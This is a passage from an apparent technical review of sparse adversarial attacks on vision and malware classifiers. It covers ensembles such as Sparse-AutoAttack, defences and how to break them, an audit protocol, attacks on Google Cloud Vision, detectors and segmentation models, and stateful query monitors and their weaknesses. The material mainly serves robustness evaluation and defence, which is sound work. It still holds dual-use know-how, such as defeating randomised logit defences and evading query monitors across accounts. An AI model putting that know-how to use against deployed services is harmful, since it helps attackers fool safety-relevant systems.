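Since neither kind of attack is best in every case, Zhong and Liu combined them in Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to fool the model.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $k = 20$. sAT and sTRADES are L0 models that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD. Fast-LS-L0 is a newer L0 model, described below. The last column gives an upper bound on how much Sparse-RS lowered robust accuracy beyond the two gradient-based attacks.

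| Model | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Added by search, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training (ResNet-18) | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 2.4 points |
| L2 training (ResNet-18) | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% | 0.9 points |
| L1 training | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% | 1.0 points |
| L0 training against PGD0 | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 7.5 points |
| sAT | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 39.1 points |
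| sTRADES | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 20.0 points |
| Fast-LS-L0 | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 4.2 points |

Sparse-RS accounted for almost all of the successful attacks on sAT and sTRADES. The two Sparse-PGD versions together could have done somewhat better than either did alone, but even if they fooled entirely different images, Sparse-RS still added at least 30 points on sAT and 15 on sTRADES. An audit that used only gradient-based attacks would have more than doubled sAT's apparent robustness.

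On 1,000 images and the sTRADES model, the three attacks took 45, 42 and 59 minutes when run separately, and the ensemble took 148 minutes. Passing only the surviving images to the next attack saved no time because nearly all the images survived.

Zhong and Liu blame the spoiled gradients on the pixel budget, since projecting back to $k$ pixels can turn an update far away from the gradient. But Sparse-PGD projects in the same way on every model, and it beats Sparse-RS on those with L1 and L2 training, so the training must matter too. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient ranks candidate pixels partway through a search. On sAT and sTRADES, the pixels it ranked higher tended to be the worse ones. Colours chosen by the gradient's sign also improved the loss less often than random colours. Both models were trained against an attack that follows the gradient,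 which seems to have made their gradients misleading.

Testing models on larger images can require both kinds of attack. On an sAT model for traffic signs with $k = 600$, robust accuracy was 88.4% under Sparse-RS and 88.6% under the better version of Sparse-PGD, but 85.4% under the ensemble. Sparse-RS can also be weaker than Sparse-PGD on a defended model. On XCiT, an adversarially trained ImageNet transformer, Sparse-RS left robust accuracy at 40.3% with $k = 50$, compared with 30.5% for Sparse-PGD.

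### The ensemble misses errors within its own budget

Zhong and Liu also tested their L0 models against solid patches, and these results cast doubt on the ensemble's main figures. Two patches of 3 by 3 pixels change at most 18 pixels, so every image with two such patches also satisfies a limit of 20 scattered pixels. The attack on scattered pixels should do at least as well, because it may use any of the same images and many more. It did much worse:

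| Model | Limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels anywhere | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | Two 3 by 3 patches (18 pixels) | 46.7% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 pixels anywhere | 61.2% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | Two 10 by 10 patches (200 pixels) | 10.0% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | One 14 by 14 patch (196 pixels) | 14.6% |

The models appear to be the same in both tests, since their ordinary accuracies match. If so, the true robust accuracy of the ImageNet-100 model at 200 pixels is at most 10.0%, and on at least half of the test images, all three attacks in the ensemble failed even though a successful adversarial image existed within the limit.

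Zhong and Liu present the patch results as a sign that training against one kind of change doesn't protect against another. That is true, but the comparison also shows that the scattered attack left the score far too high, probably because these models learned to discount isolated odd pixels. If so, a solid block works only when most of it is in place, and a search that exchanges scattered pixels gains nothing from the first few. This is the same problem as with the pair of pixels that help only together, but with more pixels.

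GRS, the newer gradient-guided search from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, was significantly stronger than the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in 8 of 18 tests and at most one point weaker in 9 of the other 10. It needs only one run, but like the ensemble, it changes pixels separately, so an evaluator should still test patch attacks.

### Defences of 2025 and 2026

L0 adversarial training is slow because every update needs an attack of about 20 steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to use a one-step attack instead. With the simplest version of this method, their CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 77.5% of the original images and 90.4% of the images altered by the one-step attack, but 0.0% after Sparse-AutoAttack. The model had learned to recognise traces of the training attack instead of resisting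 it. Evaluators should be suspicious of any model that is more accurate under attack than without one.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Fast-LS-L0, smooths the training with softer labels, a loss that mixes original and attacked images, and added noise. It reached 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, compared with more than five hours of training for sAT and sTRADES. The gradient-based attacks and Sparse-RS also give similar results on this model, so its gradients are less misleading than those of sAT. When they applied smoothing techniques to the slower sAT training, robust accuracy rose from 36.2% to 55.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack but fell from 75.3% to 74.0% under the better version of Sparse-PGD, so a test using only gradients would have missed the improvement.

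Other defences leave the model unchanged and alter the scores it returns. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor at each query. The largest logit stays the largest, so the label never changes, but the margin becomes unreliable. Suppose the current image has a logit margin of 2.0 and a better candidate has 1.8. If the random factors are 0.8 and 1.2, the attacker sees margins of 1.6 and 2.16 and rejects the better candidate.

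They tested the defence with six score-based attacks, including BruSLeAttack, and report that the attacks succeeded much less often. They also tried an attacker who averages repeated queries, which considerably increased the number of queries needed. In the example, if the factors are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the attacker needs about 60 queries per image before the difference in margins is twice its standard error. A search with 5,000 queries could then test only about 80 candidates.

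A ratio of logit differences may work better than averaging, because a factor that multiplies all the logits cancels out. For example, logits of 6, 4 and 1 give $(6-4)/(6-1) = 0.4$, and multiplying all three by 0.8 or 1.2 leaves the ratio unchanged. An attacker who sees all the probabilities can compute this ratio from their logarithms and use it as the loss. Zhong and Liu left a ratio loss out of Sparse-AutoAttack because it did not help on their models, but an audit of this defence should include one. It should also include a label-only attack, which Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge their defence does not stop.

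AAA, an older defence, shows why a defence should be tested with an attack designed for it. It reshapes the model's scores without randomness, so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves and the search gets stuck in a dip. The "Pendulum" attack reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of steps, and it raised success rates by more than 35%.

*USAD* (2026) takes a third approach and tries to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Its L0 test used Sparse-PGD with 10 to 100 pixels, and two of its three detectors caught essentially every image. The test included no random search. An audit of a detector also needs an attack whose loss counts detection as failure, because an attacker would look for images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

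### An audit protocol

These cases suggest the following procedure for a model that claims to resist sparse changes:

1. Run several attacks that fail for different reasons. A reasonable minimum is a strong gradient-based attack such as Sparse-PGD or σ-zero, a score-based search such as Sparse-RS, and a label-only attack such as SparseEvo. Add patches small enough to fit the pixel budget. If the defence changes the scores or rejects images, write an attack for that defence.
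2. Use the same images and the same limit for every attack, and test several values of $k$. Robust accuracy should keep falling as $k$ grows and end at zero, because an attacker who may change every pixel can replace the whole image. If it stops falling well above zero, the attack is at fault.
3. Count an image as broken if any attack fools the model on it. Taking the best attack's average is not enough. On the L2-trained MNIST model, PGD0 left 34.0% and CornerSearch 55.4%, and depending on how far their successes overlap, the combined figure could be anywhere from 34.0% down to zero.
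4. Restart the random attacks. If one run fools the model on a difficult image 20% of the time, five runs will do so at least once with a probability of 67%, and twenty runs with 99%.
5. Double the number of steps until the combined result stops changing. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 queries, and they stopped there because of the cost. Sparse-RS needs a new run for each budget, since its schedule depends on the total.
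6. Publish the result for every image and every attack, so that later evaluators can add their own successes to the list.

Randomised defences need further care because the model can make a mistake by chance. If it misclassifies an unaltered image 1% of the time, an attacker who submits that image 5,000 times will almost certainly see an error. The evaluator should therefore submit the attack's final image perhaps a hundred more times and compare its error rate with that of the original. During the search, the attack should average several outputs for each candidate. An evaluator with full access can also attack the model with the randomness switched off, then test the resulting image with it switched back on.

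Some warning signs of spoiled gradients take little compute to check. One is search beating a strong gradient-based attack by a wide margin, as it did on sAT. Another is a restricted attack beating a more general one, as the patches did. The evaluator can also test the gradient directly by restoring the changed pixels of a partly attacked image one at a time and comparing the effects with the gradient's predictions. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found a rank correlation of 0.94 between the quality of these predictions and the gap between Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD across 12 CIFAR-10 models.

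### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack proves little, because it leaves almost all possible alterations untried. Changing 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, each to one of eight colours, allows about $6 \times 10^{59}$ alterations. If 10,000 of them, drawn at random, all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the alterations would succeed. That still allows about $2 \times 10^{56}$ successful ones. A guided search is far more effective than random draws, but its failure supports no such confidence statement, because its rules determine which alterations it tries.

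An attack's failure at one $k$ doesn't show that it would fail at a larger $k$, or that another kind of search would fail. ABS had about the same error under Pointwise and CornerSearch, but Sparse-RS nearly doubled it.

Only a certified defence can guarantee robustness, by proving for some images that no change within the budget alters the label. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A model with 30% certified accuracy and 60% accuracy under the best attacks therefore has a robust accuracy between 30% and 60%. If accuracy under attack is lower than certified accuracy on the same images and with the same budget, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

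## Tests on commercial services and on tasks beyond image classification

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers that researchers ran on their own machines, where queries are free and nobody monitors for attacks. Most tests outside that setting are small.

### Google Cloud Vision

Vo and colleagues tested BruSLeAttack and Sparse-RS on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels the contents of images. The service returned a list of labels with scores, and the attack had to bring one chosen label to the top. As the loss, they used the gap between the top label's score and the target label's. Each attack could change about 250 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and make 5,000 queries. They tried ten images with each attack:

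| Original label | Target label | BruSLeAttack: queries | Sparse-RS: queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Window | 1,800 | 4,660 |
| Flower | Yellow pepper | 99 | 211 |
| Fire truck | Window | 328 | 395 |
| Vehicle | Window | 1,830 | 3,300 |
| Mushroom | Landscape | 490 | failed |
| Reflex camera | Circle | 3,800 | failed |
| Yellow lady's slipper | Flowering plant | 899 | 988 |
| Watch | Jewellery | 2,900 | failed |
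| Building | Gas | 983 | failed |
| Stop sign | Material property | 2,770 | failed |

The paper's text reports four failures for Sparse-RS, but its results for the individual images show five. Some captions give the sparsity as 0.05%, or 25 pixels, probably a misprint for 0.5%.

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. The difference in successes, ten against five, could also be due to chance ($p = 0.06$ on an exact McNemar test). The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger, because BruSLeAttack needed fewer queries on all ten images, which would happen about 0.2% of the time if the two attacks were equally fast.

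Some of the successes are less alarming than they sound because the service's labels can overlap. A yellow lady's slipper is an orchid, so "flowering plant" is correct. A car has windows, and a watch is close to jewellery. "Landscape" for a mushroom and "gas" for a building are clearer errors. Counting only targeted successes also makes Sparse-RS look weaker than it was, because in four of its five failures the top label changed to something other than the target. In the fifth, the mushroom kept its original label.

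The test shows that a sparse search can work on a commercial service whose model and image processing the attacker does not know. Ten images are too few to estimate how often it would work. Vo and colleagues say that earlier demonstrations of dense attacks on real services were no larger.

### Malware detection

The L0 limit has a more natural meaning for software than for images. A malware classifier can describe an app by a long list of features, each present or absent, so an attacker cannot change a feature slightly.

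Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on Drebin, a collection of 129,013 Android apps of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app has 545,333 possible features. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer, which reached 98.85% accuracy and missed 4.29% of the malicious apps. The attack could not remove features and could add only those from the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. These rules, meant to keep the app working, left at most 233,727 features to choose from, and the attack could add 80 or 160 of them within 10,000 queries.

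Testing every permitted feature once would take more than 23 times that budget. Sparse-RS still reached a very high success rate at both limits. It beat versions of JSMA and PGD0 that estimate gradients from queries, and its lead was largest when queries were few. Croce and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving exact rates.

This test also best matches the assumptions behind their formula for the expected number of queries, because the features are binary and the network is shallow. If a tenth of the permitted features were good enough, the formula would give about 4,000 queries for 80 additions, well within the query limit.

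The result is harder to apply to real malware scanners. The search changed lists of features, so the claim that the malware would still run depends on the manifest rule. The attack also needs the classifier's scores, which a scanner may not return.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. Song and colleagues extended RFPAR, the remember-and-forget attack, to remove objects from the detector's output. They counted an object as detected if its confidence was above 0.5, and rewarded the attack for lowering confidences and removing objects.

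They attacked two detectors, YOLOv8 and DDQ, on images from the MS-COCO validation set. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest numbers of pixels changed per step, roughly 6 and 28 in a 640-by-480 image. Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the detector finds, classifies and locates objects.

| Detector and step size | Objects removed | mAP before / after | Colour values changed | Average queries |
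|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, smallest | 65% | 0.398 / 0.218 | 521 | 1,403 |
| YOLOv8, largest | 91% | 0.398 / 0.111 | 2,043 | 1,254 |
| DDQ, smallest | 60% | 0.376 / 0.125 | 391 | 1,450 |
| DDQ, largest | 83% | 0.376 / 0.054 | 1,780 | 1,528 |

Fooling a detector takes more changes than fooling a classifier because there are several objects to hide. The paper gives the altered area on MS-COCO as 0.02%, but this does not match its own counts. Even if the 2,043 changes it reports are to colour values rather than whole pixels, they affect at least 681 pixels, or about 0.2% of a 640 by 480 image.

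Song and colleagues compared RFPAR with two earlier query-based attacks that do not limit the number of pixels they change. PRFA lowered YOLO's mAP by 0.21 with 2,949 queries, and GARSDC lowered it by 0.29 with 2,691. RFPAR also lowered it by 0.29, with 1,270 queries. This is good evidence that a sparse attack on a detector does not have to require many queries. The comparison includes no random search, so it does not show whether the attack needs a trained network.

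They also attacked YOLOv8 on one driving video from the Argoverse dataset, with frames of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels. The attack removed 94% of the detected objects with an average of 1,906 queries, but mAP fell by only 0.05. They attribute the small drop to many of the objects belonging to the same few classes. I suspect it matters more that an object counts as removed once its confidence falls below 0.5. mAP is normally computed from the full ranking of detections, including those below 0.5, so an object whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.45 can still add to the score.

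In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) present BlackCAtt, an attack that first looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to cause a detection, and then alters only those. They report that it matches or beats other black-box attacks when it is given only the boxes and labels. When it is also given the confidences, it can help other attacks find smaller changes.

### Semantic segmentation

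A segmentation model gives every pixel a class, such as road, person or sky. SegPAR, which Song and colleagues published in August 2026, attacks such models using labels alone. Two of these researchers also developed RFPAR.

In a label-only attack on a segmentation model, the attacker sees a map of labels instead of a single label. The share of labels that has changed works much like a score, so the attacker can start from the original image and add changes, as SegPAR does.

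SegPAR differs from RFPAR in two main ways. It searches separately within the region of each predicted class, so it does not spend all its queries on one easy region. It also measures progress against the model's original prediction instead of its prediction at the previous step. If one step changes a road pixel's label to "pavement" and the next changes it back to "road", SegPAR's reward subtracts a point for the second change, whereas a reward that counts any change of label would add one.

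No sparse label-only attacks on segmentation existed to compare it with, so the team adapted some from classification. Pointwise and SparseEvo restore pixels for as long as a set share of the labels stays wrong, and RFPAR uses changes in labels in place of scores. The tests covered 100 random images from each of three datasets, with 1,000 queries per image and a target of changing about 5% of the pixels. This table is for Cityscapes, a set of urban driving scenes. Each cell gives the mean intersection over union (MIoU), which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, and the share of pixels changed:

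| Model | MIoU before | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RFPAR, labels only | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 0.798 | 0.433 / 5.7% | 0.228 / 5.4% | 0.176 / 4.5% | 0.101 / 3.3% |
| PSPNet | 0.793 | 0.391 / 5.8% | 0.246 / 4.5% | 0.153 / 4.6% | 0.057 / 3.5% |
| SegFormer | 0.802 | 0.594 / 10.5% | 0.602 / 5.3% | 0.566 / 4.5% | 0.341 / 4.0% |
| SETR | 0.780 | 0.607 / 9.1% | 0.602 / 5.7% | 0.527 / 4.5% | 0.481 / 3.9% |

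SegPAR did the most damage with the fewest changes on every model. The last two models, which are transformers, resisted the attacks better than the convolutional networks, as ViT-B/16 did in untargeted attacks on classifiers.

The budget of 1,000 queries puts Pointwise and SparseEvo at a disadvantage, because they start from a heavily altered image and gradually restore its original pixels. A second experiment tests SegPAR better by using its reward in other searches, including Sparse-RS. On DeepLabV3, Sparse-RS then reduced MIoU to 0.152 on Cityscapes, 0.092 on ADE20K (everyday scenes with 150 classes) and 0.258 on VOC2012 (20 common kinds of object). SegPAR reached 0.101, 0.080 and 0.238. Random search with a suitable loss therefore came close to SegPAR on ADE20K and VOC2012, though it changed about 4.8% of the pixels, compared with 2.2% to 3.3% for SegPAR.

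These attacks are sparse only in a loose sense. A full Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so 3.3% of them is roughly 70,000. That share is more than thirty times the 0.1% that is usually enough to fool an ImageNet classifier.

Adversarial training helped on Cityscapes, where a defended DeepLabV3 kept an MIoU of 0.428 under the SegPAR attack. On VOC2012, the defended model's MIoU was 0.297, little better than the undefended model's 0.238. The team suspects that image resolution explains part of the difference.

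SegPAR often beat the white-box attack PGD0 and came close to Sparse-PGD. But the white-box attacks were limited to 200 gradient steps at each sparsity level, which PGD0 split into 20 restarts of ten steps each. Longer runs might well restore their lead over SegPAR.

### Hidden scores, query limits and image processing

A service can make all these attacks harder by withholding scores. Attackers must then use label-only methods, which need more queries or more changed pixels. Attacks remain possible, however, and honest customers lose access to the scores too.

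Charging per query has a similar effect. The Google test used about 50,000 queries across its twenty attacks, and a Google research credits programme partly funded the work. At a hypothetical price of $2 per thousand queries, BruSLeAttack would cost about $3 per image, based on its average of about 1,590 queries, and a label-only attack with 20,000 queries would cost $40. This would discourage someone who wants to alter thousands of images but not someone who needs only one.

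Song and colleagues propose limiting users to about 1,000 queries in a short period to protect detectors, and 400 to protect convolutional classifiers. They did not test these limits. Both are close to RFPAR's average query counts, so attacks on many of the easier images would still succeed. Sparse-RS usually finishes well within either limit on an undefended ImageNet classifier. On Google Cloud Vision, five of BruSLeAttack's ten successes took fewer than 1,000 queries, and two took fewer than 400.

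Time is a stronger barrier for video. An attack that needs 1,900 queries per frame would take 95 seconds per frame at a hypothetical rate of 20 queries per second, and by then the scene in front of a moving car's camera would have changed.

Resizing and compression can weaken changes to single pixels. If a service halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, a white pixel among three greys of 0.4 becomes a grey of 0.55, so a change of 0.6 shrinks to 0.15. There appears to be no published measurement of how much this reduces the success of sparse query-based attacks. The attack may need more queries but still succeed, because every answer reflects the processed image and the search keeps only changes that still work after processing. An image prepared on one system and submitted to another with different processing would be more likely to fail.

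### Monitoring queries

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suspected in 2016 that carefully analyzing queries could stop attacks like theirs. Later researchers developed this idea under the name stateful detection. As *AdvQDet* (2024) describes it, the service stores past queries, finds the one most similar to each new query, and uses the match to judge whether the new query is part of an attack.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes two weaknesses of simple query monitors. They raise false alarms when honest users send similar images, and an attacker who knows about the monitor can adapt the queries to stay below its threshold. Monitors that track each account separately also miss attackers who use several accounts.

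Newer monitors look for patterns across many queries. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports detection rates of 98.9% to 99.9% for three query-based attacks on a CIFAR-10 model, even when the attacker mixed in unrelated images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) compares images and also checks for patterns in the scores over time. An attacker creates such a pattern by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Frames from a security camera may look alike, but their content does not depend on earlier scores. The monitor detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier monitor. It also remained effective against an attack designed to evade detection.

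A false-alarm rate of 6% may still be too high for a large service. If one sequence in a thousand is an attack, the monitor raises about 60 false alarms for every attack.

The attacks named in these two papers' results are all dense. Sparse attacks may be easier to spot, since two Sparse-RS queries that each change 50 pixels of the same ImageNet image differ from each other in at most 100 of its 50,176 pixels. But a monitor that compares only small samples of each image could react differently to scattered changes, so it needs its own test with sparse attacks. Monitoring also requires queries to pass through the provider's servers. An attacker who has a copy of the program, such as a malware scanner installed on a phone, can query it without using those servers.
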